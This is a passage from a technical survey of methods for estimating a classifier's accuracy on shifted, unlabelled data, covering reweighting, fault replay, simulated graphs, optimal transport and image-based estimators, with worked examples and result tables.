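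Unlabelled data can identify a sparse joint shift only if the unchanged columns still help to distinguish the classes. Formally, for any two candidate sets of changed columns, the classes' joint distributions over the columns in neither set must be linearly independent, which means that no class's distribution is a weighted sum of the others'. If more than half of the columns might have changed, the condition fails because two candidate sets can together cover every column, leaving none to distinguish the classes.

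Tasche (2023), in *Sparse joint shift in multinomial classification*, explains the condition as a confusion matrix for each combination of values in the changed columns. Every one of these matrices must be invertible. In the virus example, if the symptoms of young people were unrelated to their test results, no method could work out how many of the young are positive in the target, even if the symptoms of the old were very informative. (For two classes, Tasche's simplified condition requires the other columns to add information only for some values of the changed ones, which is too weak for this reason.)

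Tasche also proves that if the assumption holds for one set of columns, it still holds when more columns are added to that set. However, each added column leaves fewer to distinguish the classes. For a known set, Tasche derives a formula for updating the model's probabilities. The formula applies the reweighting step of the expectation-maximisation method within each group, using that group's class proportions.

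Another of Tasche's results helps a user choose between assuming sparse joint shift and assuming covariate shift. The user checks, without labels, whether the distribution of the other columns given the changed ones is the same in both samples. If it is, and the other columns are informative enough, the two assumptions are either both true or both false, so a user willing to assume either one can use the simpler methods for covariate shift. If the distribution differs, at most one of the assumptions is true, provided that no input in the source rules out any class.

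### How well SEES works

In a case study in the SEES paper, the researchers used real COVID-19 records and raised the share of positive tests from 40% to 80% among older people and to 50% among younger ones. The model's accuracy changed by 15.5 points. SEES-d correctly identified age as the changed column and estimated a change of 16.7 points. BBSE, which assumes label shift, estimated 26.3 points, and KLIEP, which assumes covariate shift, estimated 1.6.

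The researchers designed this case to fit the assumption. They also tested natural changes in US data, between states for employment and income and between years for insurance. The table shows the root mean square error of the estimated change in accuracy, in percentage points. This measure weights large errors more heavily than the mean absolute error does.

| Dataset | SEES-c | SEES-d | BBSE | KLIEP |
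|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | 2.9 | 3.0 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Income | 1.9 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| Insurance | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 5.0 |

SEES-c had the smallest error on all three datasets. The paper's headline figure, a 66% reduction in error, compares SEES-c with KLIEP on the insurance dataset. On that dataset, SEES-c's lead over BBSE was much smaller, and SEES-d did slightly worse than BBSE. The comparison also leaves out the error from assuming no change, so it doesn't show whether any of the methods did better than that.

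SEES was slightly less accurate than BBSE when only the class proportions changed, and its errors often grew as more columns changed. Tasche also found inconsistencies in the SEES algorithms that could keep them from finding the best weights. If the user can name the changed column, they can correct each group directly without this search.

### When another hospital shares only averages

Privacy rules often prevent a hospital from sharing patient records, even without labels, but it may publish averages, such as the share of patients with diabetes. *Estimating Model Performance on External Samples from Their Limited Statistical Characteristics* (El-Hay and Yanover, 2022) uses these averages to estimate how a model will perform at that hospital. The user needs labelled records from one hospital (the source) and a list of averages μ from the other (the target). These often include separate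 averages for patients with and without the outcome, as in the first table of many medical papers. In that case the method is not strictly label-free, since someone at the target hospital must know the outcomes.

Let z_i be the list of values for source patient i that corresponds to μ. The user looks for weights that reproduce the averages:

Σ w_i z_i = μ, with Σ w_i = 1 and every w_i ≥ 0.

Many sets of weights usually satisfy these equations, because there are far more patients than averages. The method chooses the most even set by maximising the entropy −Σ w_i log w_i. Each patient's weight is then proportional to exp(ν · z_i), where ν contains one number for each average. If no weights reproduce the averages exactly, the method allows a small mismatch.

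The weights have the same form as Mandoline's, so they fail in the same way. If the only statistics available from the target were that half of its images show night and half show rain, the method would estimate 78.75% in the first example. It would estimate 72.5% only if the statistics also included how often night and rain coincide. El-Hay and Yanover assume support overlap and what they call proximity, which roughly means that the target resembles the most even reweighting of the source data that matches the target's averages.

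El-Hay and Yanover used a simulation to test the effect of unreported combinations of features. They generated patients with ten features and reported the mean and variance of each feature for each outcome, but not the correlations between features. They measured performance by the AUC, the probability that the model gives a random patient with the outcome a higher risk than a random patient without it. The AUC was about 0.84 in the source and 0.73 in the target. With 5,000 patients, the estimate's average error was 0.011 when the correlations changed little, 0.019 when they changed moderately and 0.043 when they changed a lot.

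The weights were also a warning sign, because they became much more uneven as the correlations changed more. Their average divergence from equal weights rose from 0.41 to 4.04. At 4.04, they were about as concentrated as if 90 of the 5,000 patients shared all the weight equally.

Results on real records were good but mixed. In one test, the researchers used British primary care records and published averages to estimate how three stroke risk scores would perform in other databases. For the ATRIA score, the confidence interval included the actual AUC in three of six databases. In two others, the estimate was closer to the actual AUC than the British AUC was.

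*Estimating model performance on external data sources from their summary statistics* (El-Hay, Reps and Yanover, 2023) then tested the method on five US databases, with models that predict outcomes such as seizures in patients treated for depression. When a model used age, sex and 84 items of medical history, the estimated AUC was usually closer than the source AUC to the true AUC. When it used only age and sex, the estimate was sometimes further away.

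A larger benchmark by the same researchers, *Extensive benchmarking of a method that estimates external model performance*, reports that 95% of the errors in estimated AUC were at most 0.03. For the Brier score (the average squared difference between predicted probability and outcome), 95% of the errors were at most 0.0002. That is less impressive than it looks if the outcome is rare, because the score then depends mostly on how common the outcome is, which is often reported for the target. For a scaled version of the score, 95% of the errors were at most 0.07.

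### How an omitted attribute shows

| Method | What the user must know | Possible sign of an omission |
|---|---|---|
| Mandoline | Which attributes changed and matter, and which changed together | Attributes left out of the weighting still differ between the weighted source and the target |
| SEES | That only the labels and a few recorded columns changed | No small set of columns reproduces the target inputs |
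| Summary statistics | That the reported averages capture most of the relevant change | No weights reproduce the averages, or a few patients have most of the weight |

After weighting, the user should compare the weighted source with the target on a quantity the weights did not use. In the night-and-rain example, weighting by night alone leaves rain in 20% of the weighted source, against 50% of the target. Weighting by night and rain separately removes that difference, but rainy nights still make up only 25% of the weighted source, against 50% of the target. If nobody recorded the rain, comparing the model's confidence on the weighted source and the target may reveal the problem, since the model might be less confident on rainy nights. If it is equally confident on clear and rainy nights, this comparison will miss the problem.

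With summary statistics, the user has no target inputs to check. The software of El-Hay and colleagues compares the weighted source with the reported averages and rejects the result if any differ by more than 0.1 standard deviations, but it can't detect differences in anything the target did not report. In some of the cases where age and sex gave a poor estimate, the software produced no estimate once the 84 medical history items were included, because they suggested that the source lacked some kinds of patient found in the target, which age and sex alone had not revealed. A user in doubt can ask the other hospital for a few more averages, such as how often two important conditions occur together or the average risk that the model predicts for its patients.

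## When the change can be reproduced on labelled data

If the user knows how the inputs were damaged, they can damage the labelled source sample in the same way and measure the model's accuracy on it. Suppose a software update makes a lender's application form lose the income field in 30% of cases, and the data pipeline fills each gap with the average income. The user blanks the income in a random 30% of source applications, fills the gaps with the average and runs the model. If the model is right on 88% of complete applications and 70% of those with a filled gap, the estimated target accuracy is 0.7 × 88 + 0.3 × 70 = 82.6%.

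In general, if T is the alteration, the target accuracy is

Acc(Q) = P(f(T(x)) = y).

The user can estimate the model's accuracy under the fault by replaying the fault on the source sample, which contains both x and y. The formula requires that, without the fault, the target would have the same distribution as the source, and that the fault leaves the true labels unchanged. For example, replacing an applicant's lost income with the average doesn't affect whether the applicant repays the loan, but it changes P(y | x), because a recorded average income no longer indicates an average earner. Importance weighting fails here because it requires P(y | x) to stay the same, a condition that replaying the fault doesn't need.

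The accuracy estimate also depends on which labelled rows have their incomes blanked. If the update mostly affects self-employed applicants, and the model loses more accuracy on them when the income is missing, blanking incomes at random will give too high an estimate. A user who can see which target applications lack an income can instead blank incomes in the labelled data at the rate observed within each group.

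### Error generators

Often the user knows what kind of fault to expect but not how severe it is. In *Learning to Validate the Predictions of Black Box Classifiers on Unseen Data* (2020), Sebastian Schelter, Tammo Rukat and Felix Biessmann infer the effect of the damage from the model's outputs:

1. The user lists the expected faults and supplies an error generator for each, which is a short program that damages data in that way.
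2. The generators produce many damaged copies of a labelled sample.
3. The user runs the model on each copy and records its accuracy and the percentiles of its output scores.
4. A regression model learns to predict the accuracy from the percentiles.
5. The user computes the same percentiles on the target, and the regression model returns an estimate.

For example, suppose blanking 30% of the incomes gives a median confidence of 0.80 and an accuracy of 82.6%, while blanking 50% gives 0.72 and 79%. If the median confidence on the target is 0.76, halfway between the two, the estimate is about 81%. The relation between the model's outputs and its accuracy must be the same on the target as on the damaged copies, but the model's confidence doesn't have to be calibrated.

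An early version of the method did well on faults that the user had listed. In *Learning to Validate the Predictions of Black Box ML Models*, Redyuk, Schelter and colleagues tested it on three datasets with a logistic regression model and a neural network. The faults were missing values, numeric outliers, swapped values and adversarial attacks, which are changes designed to fool the model. The mean absolute error was 0.01 in most cases, or one percentage point if the measure is accuracy. They left combined faults and unlisted faults to future work.

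The 2020 paper reports reliable predictions in most cases, and better results than several baselines even with unlisted faults. The Spanish bank BBVA is more cautious in the documentation of its open-source version, *PerformancePredictor*. It says that the method works well when the user knows in advance what kind of covariate shift to expect, but that it can miss a drop in performance. In the bank's experiments, the method sometimes worked under label shift too.

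An unlisted fault does little harm to the estimate if it affects the model's outputs and accuracy in the same way as a listed one. But suppose a fault swaps two columns and makes the model confidently wrong. If the user listed only missing values, high confidence goes with high accuracy in every damaged copy, so the estimate will be too high.

A similar error can occur when the target is more severely damaged than the training copies. By default, BBVA's version uses a random forest, which averages the results of many decision trees and so cannot return an accuracy below the lowest one among its training copies. If the model is 70% accurate on the worst copy and 50% accurate on the target, the estimate will be at least 20 points too high. Target percentiles outside the range found in the copies are a warning sign. The user should then add copies with more severe damage and retrain the regression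 model.

BBVA's software can also create the list itself by comparing the source with the target and imitating the differences it finds. This is convenient but risky, because the software keeps the old label on every row it alters. If incomes really have fallen, it will treat poorer applicants as richer ones whose income was recorded wrongly.

It is safer to write the list by looking at how the data reach the model. In *JENGA*, an open-source tool for testing the effects of data errors, Schelter, Rukat and Biessmann name two common causes: bugs in data preparation code and unexpected changes to the format of outside data. The size of a fault is a poor guide to the harm it does. Biessmann, Golebiowski and colleagues point out in *Automated Data Validation in Machine Learning Systems* that a model may ignore many of its input columns, so damage to those columns triggers false alarms in a system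 that checks only the data.

Each regression model normally serves only one deployed model. Pham, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Evaluate*, try to avoid this limitation with MetaEvaluator, which learns from a pool of reference models and then adapts to a new model in a few steps. They trained it on altered images and on questions for databases. A generative model gave some of the images new backgrounds or weather, but it could also change the object itself by mistake. A second model therefore checked that each altered image still matched its label, and the researchers discarded those that didn't.

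### Simulated graphs

Error generators need a different form when the inputs are connected. A graph consists of nodes and links, such as research papers and the citations between them. A graph neural network (GNN) uses the features of each node and its neighbours to classify that node, for example by topic. Damage to one node can therefore change the predictions for others.

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *GNNEvaluator*, train an accuracy predictor on altered graphs:

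1. Take a part of the labelled training graph that resembles the whole.
2. Make many altered copies by removing links, cutting out smaller graphs, hiding node features and mixing nodes.
3. Run the deployed GNN on each copy and record its accuracy.
4. Compare each node in the copy with every node in the training graph, using the similarity of their embeddings. These similarities become the node's new features.
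5. Train a second GNN to predict the accuracy from the new features and the links.

On the target graph, the user repeats the comparison in step 4 and applies the second GNN. Every node gets one feature per training node, so a training graph of 100,000 nodes produces 100,000 features for each target node.

Zheng and colleagues' lowest reported error on real graphs is 2.46%. They assume covariate shift and the same classes in both graphs, so the method would fail on a paper about a new topic. *Test-time GNN Model Evaluation on Dynamic Graphs* (2025) introduces DyGEval, which extends the approach to graphs that change over time. DyGEval trains on simulated dynamic graphs and predicts measures such as NDCG, which scores how well a model ranks items. It also assumes covariate shift and an unchanged set of possible outputs.

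Simulated graphs may miss changes in homophily, the tendency of linked nodes to belong to the same class. Such changes have no equivalent in separate images or texts. *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (2026) argues that a change in homophily is a distinct type of shift, and that other shifts compound as a GNN combines information from neighbours, their neighbours and so on. Removing links at random makes a graph sparser but barely changes the share of links that join nodes of the same class. An accuracy predictor trained on copies made this way has no examples of what happens when, say, papers start to cite other fields more often.

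The 2026 paper treats label-free accuracy estimation as the main obstacle to calibrating GNNs under shift. In a test with simulated changes to node features, its estimate followed the true accuracy closely but not exactly. The problem remains open, and the paper proposes an estimator that accounts for the homophily around each node.

### Optimal transport for unknown damage

If nobody can describe the damage but the user is confident that it has not changed the true labels, optimal transport can match the damaged inputs to the source examples they resemble. *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* (Decker, Thon and colleagues, 2024) uses it for faults such as speckles on a camera lens.

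The method pairs source inputs x_i with target inputs x′_j at the lowest total cost, where the usual cost of a pair is the squared distance between its two inputs. A pair can have a fractional weight π_ij. The user finds the weights that minimise

Σ_ij π_ij · c(x_i, x′_j),

while giving every source example the same total weight and every target example the same total weight. Each target input then takes the labels of its source partners, and the user checks the model's predictions against them.

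Suppose three source patients have blood pressure readings of 120, 140 and 160, and only the last has hypertension. A model that flags readings above 150 gets all three right. A faulty monitor then adds 20 to every reading, so the target readings are 140, 160 and 180. The pairing with the smallest total squared difference keeps the patients in order, with a total of 3 × 20² = 1,200. Pairing 140 with 140 and 160 with 160 would leave 120 paired with 180, for a total of 60² = 3,600. The first pairing matches the target reading of 160 to the source reading of 140, so it gives that patient the label "healthy". The model flags that patient, so its estimated accuracy is two out of three, which is correct if the monitor is at fault.

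If the monitor works and the patients' blood pressure has risen, the same calculation gives the wrong labels. The method cannot detect that more patients are now ill, because every source example has the same total weight, which keeps the class proportions unchanged. Optimal transport is suitable only when the user has evidence of a fault and no reason to suspect a change in the population.

Decker and colleagues also use the pairs to find which features cause the loss. They undo the change in some features of a target input by replacing them with its partner's values, and see how the prediction changes. They then use Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a total fairly among contributors, to assign each feature its share of the effect. For example, an engineer might learn that only the speckles in one corner of the image cause the loss.

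### Population changes and pipeline faults together

Leest and colleagues address the case where the population changes while the pipeline is also faulty. In their churn experiment, described earlier, importance weighting was accurate only after a change in behaviour, and optimal transport did well only after a pipeline failure. They simulated the change in behaviour by including more of the less active subscribers. They simulated the pipeline failure by setting the activity columns to zero in a random half of the rows. This represents a failure of the join, the step that adds columns from another table by matching an identifier such as a user number.

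Importance weighting went wrong after the failed join because source users with no recorded activity were inactive and likely to leave, while many such users in the target were active subscribers whose records were missing. Giving more weight to the inactive source users therefore overstated the risk of users leaving. Optimal transport went wrong after the change in behaviour because it kept the old labels although more people were leaving. With both changes at once, the estimated F1 score was off by 0.11 with importance weighting and 0.36 with optimal transport, compared with 0.06 when assuming no change.

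The remedy is to use logs to identify the faults, replay those on the source sample, and correct for the rest by reweighting. Leest and colleagues give instructions for six faults:

| Fault | What the logs must show | How to replay it on the source |
|---|---|---|
| Missing field | Which values were missing before the pipeline filled the gaps | Blank the field at the target's rate and fill the gaps in the same way |
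| Failed join | Which rows found no match in the other table | Blank all columns from that table together |
| Stale snapshot | The age of the stored summary behind each prediction | Substitute a stored summary of the same age |
| Lagging event stream | The delay between the last processed event and the prediction | Remove events from that period and recompute the columns |
| Changed mapping, such as from payment codes to payment types | The raw value next to the resulting column value | Convert the source's raw values as the target pipeline does |
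| Workflow update | Which version of the code produced each row | Assign versions at the target's rates and convert the raw values accordingly |

The user can replay a changed mapping without the new code by learning the mapping from pairs of raw and converted values in the target. This works only if the source's raw values also occur in the target.

The user must estimate the weights from undamaged data, such as columns that the fault did not affect. If the fault affects rows at random, the user can also use the damaged columns, but only in target rows that the fault did not affect. The full procedure is to reproduce every identified fault in the source data, run the model on the result, and weight each right or wrong answer.

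Suppose 20% of source subscribers and 50% of target subscribers are new, and a join fails for 40% of the target rows. The model's accuracy on new subscribers is 70% with complete data and 60% after a failed join. On established subscribers, it is 90% and 65%. The failed join lowers accuracy to 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 60 = 66% on new subscribers and to 80% on established ones. Half of the target subscribers are in each group, so the estimated target accuracy is 73%. Replaying the fault without weighting gives 77.2%, and weighting without the fault gives 80%. The accuracy on the source data was 86%.

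The same calculation shows that fixing the join would raise accuracy from 73% to 80%. With the old mix of subscribers, the estimated gain would be 8.8 points instead of 7, because the fault lowers accuracy more for established subscribers.

Weighting on the unaffected columns reproduces only the part of the population change that those columns capture. If the activity data are stale, the user can correct for a younger mix of subscribers but not for a fall in listening among people of the same age.

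### Results with simulated faults

Leest and colleagues added faults to real data whose population had also changed. They used 12 TableShift datasets, the churn data, loan default records and taxi trip records. The models were linear models, LightGBM (a method that combines many decision trees) and neural networks. The table shows the average error of the accuracy estimates, in percentage points. "Weighting only" uses undamaged data for the weights, while ordinary importance weighting uses all columns.

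| Fault and data | No change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport | Weighting only | Replay only | Replay and weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing data, TableShift | 3.4 | 2.6 | 5.8 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| Missing data, churn | 13.5 | 4.9 | 6.3 | 4.5 | 12.3 | 3.0 |
| Missing data, loans | 6.7 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 5.6 | 1.5 |
| Stale data, churn | 12.6 | 5.0 | 6.4 | 4.1 | 12.7 | 3.8 |
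| Changed calculations, TableShift | 3.3 | 2.4 | 5.9 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| Changed calculations, churn | 13.5 | 3.9 | 6.4 | 3.7 | 13.2 | 3.3 |
| Changed calculations, loans | 8.6 | 2.8 | 2.1 | 5.7 | 5.4 | 1.4 |

Combining replay with weighting gave the smallest error in every row. On the churn data, most of the improvement came from weighting, because the population had changed a lot over time. On the taxi data, where the model predicts the length of a trip, most of the improvement came from replay when the calculations changed. Replay alone reduced the error in the estimated mean absolute error by 85%, while weighting alone reduced it by only 2%.

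The F1 estimates were less impressive. On the churn data, the combination was still off by about seven to eight points. On the loan data with missing values, assuming no change gave an error of 2.9 points, while the combination gave 3.4.

In every comparison, weighting reduced the error in the estimated gain from a repair. With missing data in TableShift, the estimated gain in accuracy was off by 0.47 points on average with weighting and 0.63 without. An estimate of zero gain was off by 1.48 points.

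These experiments assume that the user has identified the fault correctly and has the logs to replay it. The missing values also occurred at random, whereas real faults may affect some kinds of row more than others. A test on real incidents would therefore probably give larger errors.

### Unnoticed and interacting faults

Leest and colleagues relaxed part of this assumption by combining a population change with four simultaneous faults, only some of which the user had identified. The average error fell as the user identified more faults. Even when the user had identified only one, replay and weighting had a smaller error than ordinary importance weighting for every dataset and performance measure. They did not test what happens when the user replays a fault that never occurred.

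Faults can also do more harm together than separately. Suppose a fraud model uses two data feeds, and its accuracy is 90% if at least one works but 60% if both fail. Each feed fails in 30% of the rows. Replaying either fault alone shows no loss. If the failures are independent, both feeds fail in 9% of the rows and the accuracy is 87.3%. If a single outage causes both failures, they affect the same 30% of rows and the accuracy is 81%. The user therefore needs to replay the faults together and know how often they coincide, which can't be calculated from the separate failure rates.

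A simulated 12-week deployment of the churn model, with five faults added to real data, shows how hard it is to guess which fault matters. In week 6, a changed payment mapping did the most harm, and repairing a join that had failed for many users would have achieved little. In week 9, correcting the currency units was the best repair. The combined method identified this repair but underestimated the gain, while replay without weighting suggested it would slightly lower the F1 score. By week 12, restoring the stale activity data would have lowered the score, because the model would have missed more of the people who left.

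The method also failed to predict a sharp drop in week 8, when the share of subscribers who left almost doubled. The drop occurred even without the added faults, and the researchers did not establish its cause.

The user can check for anything missing from the list by comparing the altered and weighted source with the target. For example, if zero activity is far more common in the target, the user may have overlooked a fault, replayed one too mildly or missed a change in the population. The user may be able to tell which from the logs for the affected rows. Concept shift is still possible even if the source and target match closely.

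## Methods built for image classifiers

Even if it is unknown how the target images have changed, a user can alter labelled images in many ways and measure how the classifier's accuracy changes. Small rotations, colour changes and new backgrounds usually leave the correct label unchanged.

Which alterations are safe depends on the task. Turning a handwritten 6 upside down makes it a 9, and recolouring a photograph of a skin lesion may hide the redness that a doctor looks for.

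### Learning accuracy from altered datasets

Deng and Zheng (2020), in *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?*, treat a whole dataset as a single training example and predict the classifier's accuracy on it. Their method works as follows:

1. The user takes a seed set, which consists of labelled images from the same distribution as the training data that the classifier has not seen.
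2. The user makes an altered copy of the whole set. A program cuts out the object in each image and pastes it onto a random patch of an unrelated photograph. It then applies three transformations, chosen at random from rotation, translation, brightness, colour, sharpness and automatic contrast.
3. The user runs the classifier on the copy and measures its accuracy with the original labels.
4. The user measures how far the copy is from the training data.
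5. After repeating steps 2 to 4 many times, the user has a meta-dataset, and fits a regression model that predicts accuracy from distance.
6. The user measures the distance of the target images from the training data, and the regression model converts it into an estimated accuracy.

The distance compares image features, the numbers that the network computes just before its final layer. Let μ₀ and Σ₀ be the mean and covariance matrix of the features on the training data, and μ and Σ those on another dataset. The Fréchet distance is

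‖μ₀ − μ‖² + Tr(Σ₀ + Σ − 2(Σ₀Σ)^½),

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With a single feature, this is the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. If the feature has mean 2 and standard deviation 1 on the training data, and mean 5 and standard deviation 3 on the target, the distance is 3² + 2² = 13. As Yu and colleagues note in their survey, the formula assumes that the features follow a normal distribution. Otherwise it can miss differences that don't affect the means and covariances.

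In Deng and Zheng's tests, accuracy fell steadily as the distance grew, with a rank correlation of about −0.91 for both handwritten digits and photographs of objects.

One of the two regression models tested is a straight line. The other is a small neural network that also receives the mean features and a compressed form of the covariance matrix, so it can use the direction of the change as well as its size. The digit classifier was trained on MNIST and tested on USPS (scanned digits) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). The object classifier was trained on 12 classes from COCO, such as dog and bus, and tested on images of the same classes from PASCAL, Caltech and ImageNet. The table compares the estimates with the true accuracy, in per cent. The last column gives a simpler estimate, the share of images on which the classifier's confidence exceeds 0.9.

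| Target | True accuracy | Straight line | Neural network | Confidence above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 25.5 | 26.3 | 27.5 | 7.0 |
| USPS | 64.1 | 50.1 | 64.1 | 32.9 |
| PASCAL | 86.1 | 83.9 | 87.8 | 78.6 |
| Caltech | 93.4 | 79.8 | 89.4 | 87.7 |
| ImageNet | 88.8 | 83.2 | 91.8 | 81.3 |

The neural network's root mean square error was 1.5 points on digits and 3.0 on objects, compared with 9.9 and 8.6 for the straight line. The digit results are better evidence because the true accuracies there are far apart. On objects, they are so close together that always guessing 89% would also have given an error of 3.0 points. The object classifier had also been pretrained on ImageNet, so ImageNet was not an entirely new kind of data for it.

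The confidence estimate depends heavily on its threshold. With a threshold of 0.7 instead of 0.9, its error was 1.5 points on objects, half the neural network's error, but 18.1 points on digits. Average thresholded confidence (ATC), which sets the threshold on source data, was not yet available for comparison.

Distance alone can mislead, as it does for Caltech. Caltech's photographs are easy to classify because they have plain backgrounds and prominent objects, but they look very different from the cluttered scenes in COCO. Because the distance is large, the straight line predicts a low accuracy. The neural network did better, and Deng and Zheng suggest this is because the meta-dataset already contained copies with plain backgrounds, on which accuracy was high.

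A user can fit both models and compare their accuracy estimates. The estimates differed by 14 points on USPS and 10 on Caltech, the two targets on which the straight line was furthest off, and by one point on SVHN, where both were close to the true accuracy. A large difference is therefore a reason to label some target images.

The neural network needs far more computing than the straight line. For digits, Deng and Zheng made 3,000 copies of a set of 10,000 images, so the classifier had to label 30 million images. The straight line has only two parameters and worked well with as few as 50 copies.

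### What the altered copies must cover

The user needs a way to separate each object from its background. This is easy for MNIST, where every pixel is either digit or background, and COCO includes outlines of its objects. For other datasets, the user may have to draw outlines, run a segmentation model, or skip the background step and rely on the other alterations.

A harder condition to meet is that the copies must resemble the real change closely enough for the learned relation to hold. Deng and Zheng partly tested this by altering the three object datasets in ways that the meta-dataset did not contain, such as shearing the image or cutting out a patch. The neural network's estimates remained reasonable, but these alterations were still artificial, and accuracy can be harder to estimate under real changes.

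Later figures support this concern. Wang, Chen and Su (2023), in *Toward Auto-Evaluation with Confidence-Based Category Relation-Aware Regression*, list errors from earlier work for regression on the Fréchet distance. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, the error was 1.9 points on artificially corrupted images and 1.0 on CIFAR-10.1, which its makers collected to resemble the original test set. The error was 7.7 points on CIFAR-F, another set of real images. For a digit classifier, it was 11.9 points on Digital-S, a real-world set.

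Wang and colleagues reduced the last two errors to 2.7 and 2.6 points by using the classifier's probabilities to describe each dataset. For each class, their method sorts the images into groups with high, medium and low confidence, then summarises the probabilities within each group. Unlike features alone, these summaries show which classes the classifier confuses. The method can also estimate the accuracy for each class, although with errors between 4 and 15 points. It did worse than the Fréchet distance on CIFAR-10.1, with an error of 1.8 points. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the quality of the altered copies.

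The alterations also leave the class proportions unchanged. If the target contains many more buses than the seed set, its mean features move towards those of buses, even if the buses themselves look the same. The regression model may treat this label shift as a change in appearance. A user who expects the proportions to change can add copies of the seed set in which some classes are more common.

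Such copies cannot reproduce every change. Deng and Zheng point out that if the target has entirely different classes, the regression model still returns an estimate, which is clearly wrong. They suggest adding such cases to the meta-dataset or using a separate detector to reject unfamiliar images.

### Predicting how far an image was turned

The Caltech images were far from the training data but easy to classify, so a measure of difficulty may be more useful than a measure of distance. Deng, Gould and Zheng (2021), in *What Does Rotation Prediction Tell Us about Classifier Accuracy*, use the network's accuracy on a second task, for which the user knows the right answers without labelling anything:

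1. The user adds a second output to the classifier and trains both outputs together. The new output predicts whether someone has turned the image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees.
2. The user makes altered copies of a labelled set, measures both the classification accuracy and the rotation accuracy on each copy, and fits a straight line through the results.
3. The user turns every target image in all four ways and counts how often the second output is right.
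4. The line converts this rotation accuracy into an estimated classification accuracy.

The two accuracies rose and fell together across the altered copies, with a correlation of 0.98 for a CIFAR-10 classifier, 0.88 for the COCO classifier, and at least 0.91 in tests with 100 or 200 classes. Deng and colleagues suggest that this happens because both outputs use the same features, so both accuracies fall when unfamiliar images make those features less suitable.

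The estimates for real targets were less precise than these correlations suggest. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

| Target | True accuracy | Estimate from rotation |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 23.1 | 24.8 |
| USPS | 65.5 | 53.1 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 88.2 | 91.9 |
| Caltech | 92.6 | 90.7 |
| PASCAL | 86.4 | 89.3 |
| ImageNet | 87.8 | 91.0 |

The estimate for CIFAR-10.1 was off by 3.7 points, clearly better than the 6.6-point error from assuming no change. On the three object datasets, a constant guess of 89% would again have done as well. The estimates ranked ImageNet slightly above Caltech, although the classifier was nearly five points more accurate on Caltech. The estimate for USPS was 12 points too low, similar to the estimate from the straight line based on distance.

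The method fails on images that have no natural upright position. Deng and colleagues mention balls and aeroplanes, for which even a person may be unable to tell how far the image was turned. Microscope slides and satellite photographs probably have the same problem.

A change in the share of images with no clear upright position can distort the estimate even if classification accuracy stays the same. Suppose the second output predicts the rotation correctly for 95% of images with a clear upright position and 25% of images of balls, which is what guessing would give. If balls make up 10% of the source and 40% of the target, rotation accuracy falls from 88% to 67%. If the fitted line has a slope of one, the estimated accuracy also falls by 21 points, even if the classifier recognises balls perfectly. The user can look for this problem by measuring rotation accuracy for each class in the source,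 since classes near 25% provide no information.

Training the second output changed the accuracy of three networks on CIFAR-10 by at most 0.2 points. Performance on a jigsaw task, in which the network predicts how the pieces of an image were rearranged, also tracked classification accuracy well, but training on this task lowered the classifier's accuracy by about two points. The main obstacle is that the user must be able to train the model, which rules out most classifiers bought from a supplier. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) left rotation prediction out of its comparison of estimators for this reason.

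### Counting predictions that survive small alterations

A user who can't train the model can still test how stable its predictions are. In *Predicting Out-of-Domain Generalization with Neighborhood Invariance*, Ng, Hulkund and colleagues (2022) make ten slightly altered versions of each target image and classify them along with the original. The image's neighbourhood invariance is the share of these 11 versions that receive the most common label. If the classifier labels nine versions "dog" and two "wolf", the invariance is 9/11, or 0.82. The user averages the invariance over all the target images. Because the calculation doesn't use the true label, a classifier that labels all 11 versions of a dog "wolf" has an invariance of 1.

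The idea is that a classifier that ignores irrelevant changes has learned a simpler rule, which should work better on new data. Ng and colleagues assume that the shift is a covariate shift and that the alterations don't change the correct label.

Converting a neighbourhood invariance score into an accuracy requires further data. Ng and colleagues fitted a straight line using other models whose accuracy on the target they had measured with labels. A user without target labels could instead fit the line on altered copies of the source, as in the two previous methods, but the paper doesn't test this. Without a line, the score can still help a user choose between several models.

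The table shows the results for images altered with RandAugment, which combines random changes to an image. The first two columns of figures give the share of model pairs that each method put in the right order, calculated from the reported rank correlations. The last two give the mean absolute error in points after fitting the line. The ATC results are for the better of its two versions, with the same line-fitting applied to its estimates.

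| Target | Right order, invariance | Right order, ATC | Error, invariance | Error, ATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variants of ImageNet | 86% | 85% | 11.9 | 11.4 |
| ImageNet-A | 79% | 62% | 31.2 | 32.0 |
| Variants of CIFAR-10 | 88% | 77% | 3.1 | 3.6 |
| Digits | 82% | 84% | 5.3 | 6.2 |

Invariance had its clearest advantage on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that an earlier model had misclassified. But its accuracy estimates there were off by 31 points, even though the line used to convert scores to accuracy was fitted with target labels from other models. The score is therefore much better for ranking models than for estimating one model's accuracy.

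The choice of alteration matters most for small, simple images. On digits, erasing random patches or flipping and cropping the image ranked more pairs of models incorrectly than correctly, because these changes can make a digit unreadable. Ng and colleagues propose checking an alteration without labels by comparing the entropy of the classifier's output probabilities on the altered and original images. Entropy is high when the classifier is unsure. In their tests on digits, alterations that raised the average entropy by more than about 0.1 failed.

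The score also fails if the classifier gives nearly every image the same label, because its predictions are then stable even though its accuracy may be no better than chance. Counting how often the classifier predicts each class can reveal this problem. When Ng and colleagues simulated a target moving gradually away from the training data, the correlation between invariance and accuracy fell to zero and then became negative. ATC failed in the same way. In ODP-Bench, the score ranked models well on many sets of photographs but tended to reverse their order on tissue slides, cell images and chest X-rays.

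### Checking the classifier against an image-text model

A classifier's own outputs may not reveal its errors if it is consistently and confidently wrong. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares the classifier with an outside model, such as CLIP. CLIP, trained on a large, varied collection of images and captions, measures how similar an image is to any piece of text. By comparing an image with the name of each class, it can classify images without training for the task. The method, Fused Reference Alignment Prediction (FRAP), has four steps.

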